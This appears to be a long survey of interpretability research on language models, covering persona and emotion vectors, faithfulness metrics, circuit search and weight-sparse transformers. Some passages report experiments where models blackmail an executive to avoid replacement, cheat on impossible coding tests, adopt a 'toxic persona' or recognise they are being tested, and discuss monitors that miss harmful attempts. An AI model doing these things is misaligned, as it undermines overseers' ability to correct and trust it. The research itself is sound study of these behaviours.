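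To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from ordinary pre-training text. They compared each feature's average activity before and after the narrow training, took the 1,000 that had increased most, and steered with each one. They kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models.

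The toxic persona feature is better evidence of existing structure than a persona vector, because nobody wrote a prompt asking for a toxic persona. The researchers selected the ten features for their effect on misbehaviour, so that effect is less surprising. But the toxic persona feature was also among the 100 that increased most when the researchers looked only at the training examples, not the tests for misbehaviour. Its activity rose when just 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero for misbehaviour on those tests. Misbehaviour appeared only when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

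OpenAI's reasoning models provide evidence that doesn't depend on steering. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, o3-mini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" persona.

The change is more complicated than a single villain replacing the Assistant. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm. Raising the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but did not increase factual errors, whereas raising a satire feature did. No retrained model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. The change was also easy to reverse, since 35 short training steps on secure code removed nearly all the misbehaviour.

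### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations for that emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed directions that also vary in neutral text. As with persona vectors, the researchers chose the categories, but they discovered how the vectors are arranged. The main direction of that arrangement correlates 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The researchers consider this unsurprising, since word embeddings might show the same.

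The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers, although the user said they felt great.

The steering experiments used the test in which an AI assistant facing replacement discovers an executive's affair. They were run on an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one recognised the test too often. Without steering, the early version attempted blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical size of the residual stream, raised this to 72%. Adding "calm" at the same strength, or subtracting "desperate", reduced it to zero. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the emotion is positive or negative.

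In another experiment, Claude had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. As the steering went from subtracting "desperate" to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one such run, Claude cheated even though its writing was as measured as usual and showed no sign of desperation.

The model uses these vectors for other characters as well as the Assistant, however. Sofroniew and colleagues found that nearly the same directions represent the emotions of whoever is speaking, whether that is the user, the Assistant or "Person 1" in an invented dialogue, and that a separate set represents the other speaker's emotions. They also looked for a lasting record of how a character feels. A classifier trained on labelled dialogues did well on similar dialogues, but in ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content. The vectors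 track the emotion relevant to the next few words. If a writer describes a friend as calm and later refers to "her", the "calm" vector becomes active again at that word, presumably because attention retrieves the emotion from the earlier description.

Post-training makes Claude's vectors for "brooding" and "reflective" more active than in the base model, and those for "playful" and "exuberant" less active. The shifts on neutral and distressing prompts correlate at 0.90, so this looks like a general change of temperament.

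### Tone or character?

Even if all these experiments are right, they may not have found a character. A direction might change a model's tone, and so some of its choices, without being part of anything that holds its traits together. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) gives this objection some support. In two models, steering worked best for overall style, such as formal tone, bullet points and capital letters, and many other traits were hard to produce without making the text incoherent. But the study tested writing habits more than values, and the cheating that left no trace in Claude's tone shows that some directions do more than change style.

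*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) is harder to reconcile with a stable character. It reports a direction that predicts which of two tasks the Assistant prefers, and tests the effect of steering with it while the model plays six personas. Pushing one task up the direction and the other down moved the chance of choosing the first from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over the personas. If the direction contained the Assistant's own values, steering with it should have made an evil persona kinder, but on open-ended questions it seemed to make the persona more evil. The direction may therefore represent whatever the current character favours, or just how closely the model follows its persona prompt. Either way, the model seems to use the same mechanism for every character, and something else must determine which character it plays.

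The text of the conversation may be most of what persists from one step to the next. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the weights connect these steps, and calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reply that attention carries much more. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token can draw on 64,000 connections to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. They also regard research on personas as evidence of coherent characters that can recur across conversations. The number of connections is a weak argument against Birch, since anyone with the transcript and the weights can recompute everything those connections carry. Their case is stronger if what matters is how the model uses the information while it runs, since the stored activations contain interpretations that the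 words alone do not.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. On one view, the network only simulates characters and has no aims of its own. On another, it has aims and plays the Assistant to further them. Persona vectors and the assistant axis are poorly suited to deciding between these views because both come from subtracting one character's activations from another's, which would cancel out anything that stays the same across characters.

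## How much has been explained, and how far can the explanations be trusted?

Researchers can explain nearly everything about the small network that adds on a circle, but only a small part of what any large language model does. Jacob Hilton could only guess at the share for leading models, because researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a computation they have explained. But they can measure how well a model works when they replace part of it with their explanation.

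### Measuring what an explanation leaves out

Suppose an explanation, such as a list of active features, gives the value ĥ for an activation that is really h. Barez and colleagues define two common scores for it:

unexplained variance = average of |h − ĥ|² / average of |h − mean of h|²

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with ĥ) / (ablated loss − original loss)

The ablated loss is the model's loss when zeros or an average replace the activation. Unexplained variance depends only on the size of the errors, while loss recovered also depends on how later layers process those errors.

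Both scores can be high even when the explanation leaves out something important. For example, an activation might contain two numbers, one that tracks the topic of the text and is 4.36 or −4.36, and one that tracks whether a statement is true and is 1 or −1. If each number takes its two values equally often, the total variance is 4.36² + 1², or about 20. An explanation that gets the topic number exactly right but always sets the truth number to 0 still recovers about 95% of the variance.

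Now suppose that on yes-or-no questions, the model's score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no" by three times the second number. The original model gives the right answer a probability of 95%, which is a loss of 0.05. With the explanation in place, the two scores are equal, so the model gives each answer a probability of 50%. If these answers make up 5% of all tokens and only the topic matters for the rest, the losses might be as follows.

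| | Original | With the explanation | With the average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tokens (95%) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Yes-or-no answers (5%) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All tokens | 1.90 | 1.93 | 4.78 |

The explanation recovers about 99% of the loss over all tokens but none of it on the yes-or-no answers. Similarly, the dictionary for GPT-4 scored high on this measure despite a large drop in performance.

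The choice of ablation also affects the score. If the original loss is 2 and the explanation raises it to 2.5, the explanation recovers 83% when the ablated loss is 5, but 95% when a harsher ablation raises that loss to 12.

For circuits, Barez and colleagues recommend measuring what happens both when the circuit works alone and when it is missing:

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit / performance of the full model

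necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / performance of the full model)

Sufficiency and necessity can differ widely. The circuit for the repeated name in GPT-2 has a sufficiency of 0.87, but its name movers have a necessity of only 0.05, because backup heads take over when researchers remove the name movers. Someone who measured only necessity would conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

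### Proving a model's accuracy from an explanation

A stricter test is to use the explanation to prove something about the model. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest number in a list of four, each between 0 and 63. The transformers have one attention head and no MLP, and differ only in random seed. Their average accuracy across all possible lists is 99.92%.

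The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Its score for a number rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by 1, so each number gets e^1.24 (about 3.4) times as much attention as the number one below it. Given 12, 40, 38 and 7, the head puts about 92% of its attention on 40 and nearly all the rest on 38, and the model outputs 40.

Anyone can prove the accuracy of such a model without understanding it, by running it on all 16.8 million lists. An explanation makes a shorter proof possible. For example, because the head returns a weighted average, the researchers could show that the model must be right about a list if it is right about certain simpler lists made from the same numbers. They then had to check only lists with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs also use how attention grows with the size of a number.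 Where the explanation leaves part of the model undetermined, the proof must use the worst-case value for that part.

| Method of proof | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with size | 2 million | 70.2% |

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests whether an explanation is both simple enough to allow a short proof and accurate enough to allow a high guarantee. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of the link between accuracy and the guarantee. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose attention fitted the simple description more closely.

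The gap between 70.2% and 99.92% comes from small residual errors that nobody has explained. Suppose a computation contains 100 errors, each of them 1 or −1 at random. Their sum typically has a magnitude of about 10, but a proof must allow for 100 unless it can rule out that they all have the same sign. When the researchers simplified each matrix behind the attention scores separately, the worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

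Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel out. If so, the problem would get much worse in a model with dozens of layers, and a low guarantee there might be due more to what a proof requires than to any fault in the explanation. They suggest that future work could settle for arguments about the typical case instead of the worst case.

### Many explanations for one network

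Several different explanations of a network may all get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could test every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly on their own, and they could interpret each one as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

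So many interpretations are possible because a neuron's activation can take many values, while a logic gate's output is only on or off. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if an analyst counts anything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if the cutoff is 1.5.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching the network for each. An algorithm counted as a match only if changing one of its intermediate values always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms met this requirement, and together they fit the network in 159 ways.

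The problem was worse in wider networks. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. No network had just one interpretation, and preferring the simplest didn't single one out.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Language models can be tested on far more inputs. Networks that learned several logic gates at once also had fewer interpretations than those that learned one, at least up to four gates. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that large transformers may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem of multiple valid explanations to disappear there should show why.

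Some of this variety may also come from the network itself. If two separate circuits can each do a task alone, as with GPT-2's name movers and their backups, each is a correct but incomplete explanation of the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues therefore suggest stricter criteria, which also require an explanation to justify what it leaves out.

Careful explanations of real networks have needed this kind of revision. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed an account of how small networks learn group operations, which include addition with a remainder. Barez and colleagues recount that a 2024 study called this account incomplete and proposed another, and that a 2025 study found both incomplete and offered a broader one that covers them. Each of the earlier accounts had seemed well supported when it appeared, though a healthy science might progress this way.

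### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Researchers usually choose between rival explanations by intervening on the model, but interventions can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching an activation along a chosen direction can change a model's behaviour by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, x and y. The number x is 1 for French text and −1 for English text, but no later component uses it. The number y is 0 on every real input, although a later component would make the model write French if y were positive. The model in fact chooses its language by some other route. An analyst now patches along the diagonal direction, in which x and y rise together, so that the English run matches the French run in that direction:

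French run = (1, 0)

English run = (−1, 0)

patched English run = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Because y is now 1, the model writes French, and the analyst mistakenly concludes that the diagonal represents the language of a text. The diagonal combines a component that tracks language but has no effect on the output with another that affects the output but never tracks language.

In this example, simple checks would expose the mistake. Patching x alone does nothing because no component uses it, and patching y alone does nothing because it is 0 in both runs. Copying the whole activation from the French run also does nothing. Makelov and colleagues examine what further evidence an analyst needs before trusting patching along directions, but they don't conclude that the method is useless.

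Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors, who use a method of this kind, replied in 2024. As Méloux and colleagues summarise one of their arguments, an explanation that lets people predict and control a model is useful whether or not the pathway is the usual one. This is a good defence of using the method to steer a model but a poor defence of using it to monitor one, because a warning system that watched y would miss French that the model wrote by its normal route.

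### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Always looking for the smallest circuit that performs a task might avoid some of these problems, but the search can require too much computation. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but these form about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets, far too many to test one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed that many searches of this kind are intractable in general. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no method for these searches can be both fast and correct for every network.

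Researchers therefore use shortcuts, such as removing components one at a time and leaving out those the task doesn't need. The result can depend on the order of removal. Suppose a model can do a task with component A alone, or with B and C together. If the analyst tests B first, the search ends with A. If the analyst tests A first, the model can still do the task without it, so the search ends with B and C. Neither of those can then be removed, even though A alone would have been a smaller set.

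The proof shows that any fast method would fail on some networks, but not that trained language models are among them. Software for scheduling and for checking computer chips routinely solves large problems that are just as hard in the worst case, because the problems that come up in practice have structure the software can exploit. Researchers may also be content with a circuit that is somewhat too large. The circuit for the repeated name was larger than necessary, but it still helped to predict GPT-2's mistakes.

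The result is a bigger obstacle to proving that a model contains no circuit for a certain behaviour, since a shortcut may miss one. Some researchers are still trying to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

### Current standards of evidence

Barez and colleagues complain that studies often report hand-picked examples, leave out failures, and emphasize an explanation's readability more than its faithfulness. They propose that researchers test every explanation for five things and publish all the results, including the bad ones.

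Besides completeness, researchers ask whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of changing that component. A finding should also be stable, meaning that it holds with a new random seed, slightly different settings and a reworded prompt.

Tests of cause and effect need controls. Removing a circuit should do more damage than removing the same number of random components, and the damage should be specific to the task the circuit is meant to explain. If removing a circuit lowers performance by 30 points on that task and by 10 points on each of two unrelated tasks, its specificity is 30/50, or 0.6, which is that task's share of the total drop.

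The last test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do on new inputs. Researchers can compare the predictions of people who have read the explanation with those of people who haven't. If readers get 70% right and the others get 68%, the readers have learned little from the explanation, however convincing they find it.

These standards are a proposal, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for success are partly arbitrary. Running every test may also be impractical in large studies. Methods with different aims are still hard to compare, because researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations and circuits by how well they reproduce behaviour.

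### The case for explaining everything

The best argument for full reverse-engineering is that a partial explanation can show that a mechanism exists but not that one is absent. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception and declares the model safe, although the circuit could be in the other 70%. The team's conclusion is even less certain if it studied a transcoder instead of the model, since the model may contain mechanisms that the transcoder lacks. Barez and colleagues recommend that such a team report only that it found no deception circuit among, say, the 10% of components that scored highest.

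Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's dictionary, is among those who defend the ambitious goal. According to Barez and colleagues, his approach is to start with measures of faithfulness that today's methods can pass, improve results on them, and then make the measures stricter. This would let researchers tell whether they were making progress while the goal was still far off.

Critics reply that researchers may never reach the goal. Attribution graphs give little insight into most prompts, and the transcoders behind them already take a lot of compute to train, even for models far smaller than the largest. Barez and colleagues also report the argument that waiting for complete understanding would delay useful products, most of which might need only partial understanding and good behavioural safeguards. And since several explanations can fit the same evidence, even a complete explanation could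 be wrong. Gao's approach partly answers the objection about compute, because better measures would be useful well before anyone explained a whole model, but it doesn't answer the objection that developers have to decide now whether to release models.

### Google DeepMind's practical turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now works on problems it thinks matter for the safety of future, more powerful AI, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are related problems it can study in today's models. Google DeepMind recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if these fail.

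In one proxy task, an audit, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams who didn't know the goal to find it. The teams used different techniques, so the audit also compared those techniques. Unlike most interpretability research, this kind of audit has a known correct answer.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports the change by citing Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognises that it is being tested. Simple steering suppressed this awareness more effectively than complex methods, so researchers could see how the model behaved without it and didn't have to explain how the model recognises a test. Zhang and colleagues likewise want the field to spend less effort on observing models and more on improving them.

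According to the summary of a 2025 interview with Nanda by Rob Wiblin, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help a great deal, provided that other safeguards filled the gaps. Taken literally, these figures mean that a monitor would catch about 81% of occurrences. If a model tried something harmful ten times and each miss were independent, the monitor would almost certainly catch at least one attempt, but it would have an 88% chance of missing at least one. It would therefore be good at revealing repeated harmful behavior, but it couldn't be relied on to prevent a single disaster. It would do much worse if the misses were not independent, for instance if the harmful concept were among the 10% that it never picks up.

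A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, just as Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The post leaves room for research driven by curiosity, but advises setting a time limit and checking the result with a proxy task at the end. That is sensible for a team with a deadline, though Nanda's own analysis of the adding network might not have passed such a check. A proxy task can also become a poor guide if future models differ from today's in important ways.

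### The case that the search for mechanisms is misguided

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that years of effort have produced little of practical use, and that this is unsurprising. Systems as complex as brains or the weather seldom have a mechanism that people can break into parts and understand, and a model that fills a terabyte may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study models from the top down, starting with broad patterns in their representations.

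This is a strong argument against the hope that one person could understand a whole model, but a weaker one against explaining one mechanism at a time. Nobody has read all the code of a large operating system, but engineers can repair it because they can look up the part they need and mostly ignore the rest. Whether the same approach works for a trained network depends on how separable its parts are. The evidence is mixed. The small circuits researchers have traced give correct predictions, but backup heads and shared neurons make them hard to isolate.

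Interpretability researchers already do some of this top-down work. Persona vectors and the assistant axis are broad patterns of the kind Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, and researchers found them without tracing a circuit. But top-down explanations can also be hard to trust, because many different directions can steer a model in the same way. Finding out which one the model uses may require the kind of detailed work that the top-down approach was meant to avoid.

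### Leaving the work to AI agents

Much of the pessimism about complete understanding comes from assuming that people would have to do the work. Qwen3-32B has 3.3 million neuron poles. At five minutes each, one person working full time would need about 150 years to label them all once, and the labels would not explain how the neurons interact. AI agents could do this work in parallel, and they could improve as the models they study become more complex. Language models already label features and neurons and test the labels on new text. Barez and colleagues describe systems that also start again when a label does badly, and newer systems that explain circuits.

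Agents may produce errors as quickly as explanations. A single model may repeat the same mistake across millions of features, whereas people on a human team disagree and notice different things. Barez and colleagues warn that agents may report mostly positive results or tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. If developers use the explanations to improve the next model, and that model writes more explanations, both the models and the explanations could get better at passing the tests without becoming more accurate.

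They suggest that human experts check a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged. This gives a good estimate of the overall error rate but can easily miss rare mistakes. If only one wrong label hid something dangerous, a 5% sample would have a 95% chance of missing it. Researchers can also test the agents on features whose meaning is already known, or try to fool them, though this tests only for mistakes that somebody has thought of.

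Agents may be useful without looking inside a model, since they can write prompts, study the answers and design the next experiment from what they learn. Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools, including models trained to describe activations in words, have so far given such agents no clear advantage. Better agents may learn to use the tools well, but for now the result suggests that a shortage of labour is not all that holds the field back. Even an agent with plenty of time needs methods that reveal something it could not learn by asking the model questions.

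## Can a transformer be made easier to read?

Ordinary training does nothing to make a model legible, so its opacity could come from the training rather than from the transformer design. The hand-made transformer that continues aabaabaab shows that the design allows a readable model, but its task is trivial. Researchers have tried to find out how hard a task a transformer can do with readable weights.

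### Programs for a transformer

Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP in 2021, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A select operation compares positions in the input, as queries and keys do. An aggregate operation averages information over the selected positions, as a head does with values. An element-wise operation works on each position separately, like an MLP.

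In simplified form, a program for finding the most frequent letter in a string is

share = average of token, over all positions

prediction = softmax(share)

If the string has three b's and two a's, the share is 3/5 for b and 2/5 for a, so b wins. A program for copying a list of different numbers needs two rounds of attention:

previous = token at the position just before this one

next = token at the position where previous = current token

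prediction = softmax(next)

If the list is 14 23 6 9 and the copy has reached 23, the program writes 6 because 6 is the number whose previous token is 23. This is the same algorithm as the induction circuit, written as a program.

Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer, so the purpose of every component is known. RASP and Tracr show that transformers can implement readable algorithms, but not whether ordinary training ever produces them.

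### From trained weights to a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style transformers in the usual way, then tried to turn each one into a short program.

Their method first translates the whole model into a version of RASP. Every route information can take through the model gets its own variable, and every attention head gets a separate select line for each pair of variables. A one-layer model with four heads becomes a program of 56 lines. Each further layer has ten times as many variables to compare, so a four-layer model with four heads per layer becomes a program of 16.2 million lines. The method also requires replacing the function that rescales the residual stream with a fixed linear operation, which works for only some models.

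They then look for lines to delete. They train a gate for each part of the program, with a penalty for every gate that stays open, and keep only the parts the predictions depend on. Where possible, they swap the remaining learned matrices for simple ones from a library, such as "same token" or "one position earlier". They count the result as a success if the program makes all the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs. For the most frequent letter, the 56-line and 16.2-million-line programs both shrink to equivalent three-line programs.

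The researchers tried 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, copying and adding binary numbers, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. They trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The table gives the results for the model that handled long inputs best on each task.

| | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
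|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Earlier researchers had conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle long ones if a short RASP program exists for the task. The table supports the stronger claim that models which succeed on long inputs often contain such a program.

The recovered programs are easy to follow. To sort a list, one model repeatedly attends to the smallest number that is larger than the current one. Another model checks brackets nested up to four deep. It averages over the whole string to get the share of each symbol, and allows another opening bracket if

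share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start markers

Since a string has exactly one start marker, this is the same as requiring fewer than four unclosed brackets, however long the string is.

The failures are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues take them as a sign that models which fail on long inputs rely on messier mechanisms. But the method also failed on a model that did handle long inputs, the one for brackets nested up to three deep, although it succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. The rule for depth three is no more complicated than the others; the method failed because that model didn't tolerate the fixed rescaling. The comparison also puts models that fail on long inputs at a disadvantage, because a program has to reproduce their mistakes. When the researchers ignored long inputs for six models that were almost perfect on short ones, three became decompilable.

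Other results also show that a model's success on long inputs only loosely predicts whether it can be turned into a program. The researchers trained ten models with different seeds to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. All ten worked on long inputs, but only seven could be turned into programs. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, the researchers turned two of ten models into programs, even though none of the ten worked reliably on long inputs. Still, these experiments show that ordinary training sometimes produces a short, readable algorithm, at least when a model is trained on a single task. The researchers doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training text is so varied, but they think it might contain such programs for particular tasks.

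### A model small enough to draw

Another way to make a model readable is to make it tiny. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (Mahajne and Moldwin, 2026) trains one whose residual stream has two numbers, so every vector in the stream is a point on a plane. The model has one layer, one attention head, 32 neurons and about 250 weights. Its vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign, and it reads at most eight tokens. After a plus sign, it has to give the most recent even number, so the answer after 5 3 8 7 + is 8.

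The trained model makes almost no errors on this rule, and a plot of its embeddings largely explains why. The even numbers are spread out, the odd numbers are bunched together, and the plus sign is far from both. This fits the task, because the model has to distinguish 4 from 8 after a plus sign but never 3 from 7. The embeddings of the eight positions line up in order. In the space where queries and keys are compared, the plus signs' queries lie close to the keys of even numbers and far from those of odd ones, and the ordering of the positions lets the head favour the latest even number.

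The researchers trained this model only to predict the next token. It is readable because it has few enough dimensions for people to see them all at once. That isn't possible for a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, so an analyst still has to choose which directions to look at.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed how transformers are trained. They trained models on Python code and, after every update, kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell during training from 100% to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

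In an ordinary model with GPT-3's width, each neuron has 12,288 input weights. If only one in a thousand could be nonzero, each neuron would have about 12 input connections. A model with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many neurons, and a person can check the connections one by one.

To test whether this helps, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which means giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. Deleting only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged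 its performance on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron or a single number that a component reads or writes. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

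A second circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over the text so far:

depth signal = number of opening brackets / number of tokens

The model closes two brackets if the signal is above a threshold, but the signal weakens as the number of tokens grows. Two brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, while two among 100 give 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make a flat list look nested. Both predictions were correct for the full model, and ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. The program that Huang and colleagues recovered avoids the problem because it compares brackets with the start marker, whose share shrinks at the same rate.

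Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even their small models were not fully readable. On harder tasks, some nodes still had several roles. The six main channels of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers thought it would be hard to trace that circuit without knowing the task in advance.

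### Small circuits that mislead

A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), confirmed most of the size difference but questioned what the small circuits show. It trained similar models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, though the advantage was weak on the task of telling questions from statements.

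Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The pruned model was more than 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". Nothing in the training text would have taught the model this rule, so pruning had probably assembled a circuit from parts that serve other purposes.

Another test used sentences that named two people of opposite sex and stopped just before a "him" or "her" that should refer to the first. Pruning often produced a circuit that worked on those sentences but almost always failed when both people were the same sex. The full model was right about 81% of the time on same-sex pairs, so it must have used a different method. The circuit likely chose the pronoun for the sex opposite to the second person's, which is correct only when the two people differ in sex.

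Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but perhaps less faithful ones. With averages, even the "he" or "she" task needed about 100 nodes. OpenAI's bracket circuit is less open to this criticism, because the researchers used it to predict mistakes that they then saw in the full model. Without such a test, a circuit's small size is weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

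One way to avoid the problem is to explain weights without choosing a task first. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models. This is the hoped-for result of sparse training, but researchers still have to explain what these weights do together.

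### Fewer active neurons

Researchers can also leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons are active at once. An early attempt from 2022, SoLU, made the neurons in an MLP compete:

activation = u × softmax(u)

Here u is the list of the neurons' inputs. Inputs of 4 and 1 become activations of about 3.8 and 0.05, so the stronger neuron dominates. More neurons became readable. But Barez and colleagues explain that the model could still pack many features into the weak activations, which a later rescaling step made large again.

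*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) closed this loophole by setting the weak activations to exactly zero. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which at most eight are active for any token. A language model labelled 100 of these neurons and used the labels to predict their activity on new text. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicts the stories equally well. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The ordinary model needs only 1,024 neurons per layer, so making the neurons easier to read this way requires an MLP eight times as wide, a far smaller penalty than that for sparse weights.

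The researchers then trained an ordinary MLP to imitate a sparse one. Each neuron in the imitation combined about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons. This is direct evidence that much the same computation can exist in both a readable and a tangled form, and that having too few neurons can cause the tangling.

A readable model is also useful for testing other tools, because its neurons provide correct answers to check against, which ordinary models lack. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer and compared the directions each tool found with those the neurons write. The average similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, where 1 is a perfect match. Both tools had the advantage of being given the true number of neurons and the number active at once.

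### Can legible models become useful?

None of these experiments has produced a readable model that could replace a commercial one. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes weight-sparse models that predict steps in mathematical proofs and have about 416 million weights. But at most 90% of their weights are zero, so the share of connections a typical neuron keeps is about 100 times the share in OpenAI's sparsest models.

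Changes to an existing model may be more promising. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a trained language model until each attention head attends to only a few tokens, with performance close to the original. This simplifies the attribution graphs, but the MLPs remain as hard to read as before. Other designs build an MLP from a few readable operations, such as rotations, or replace the single weight on each connection with a learned curve. Learned curves have not yet worked convincingly at the size of a large language model.

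Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to understand an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they edited the sparse model's representation of quotation-mark type and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. They suggest building a sparse model for one important subject, such as deception, because a readable copy of a whole frontier model would cost too much.

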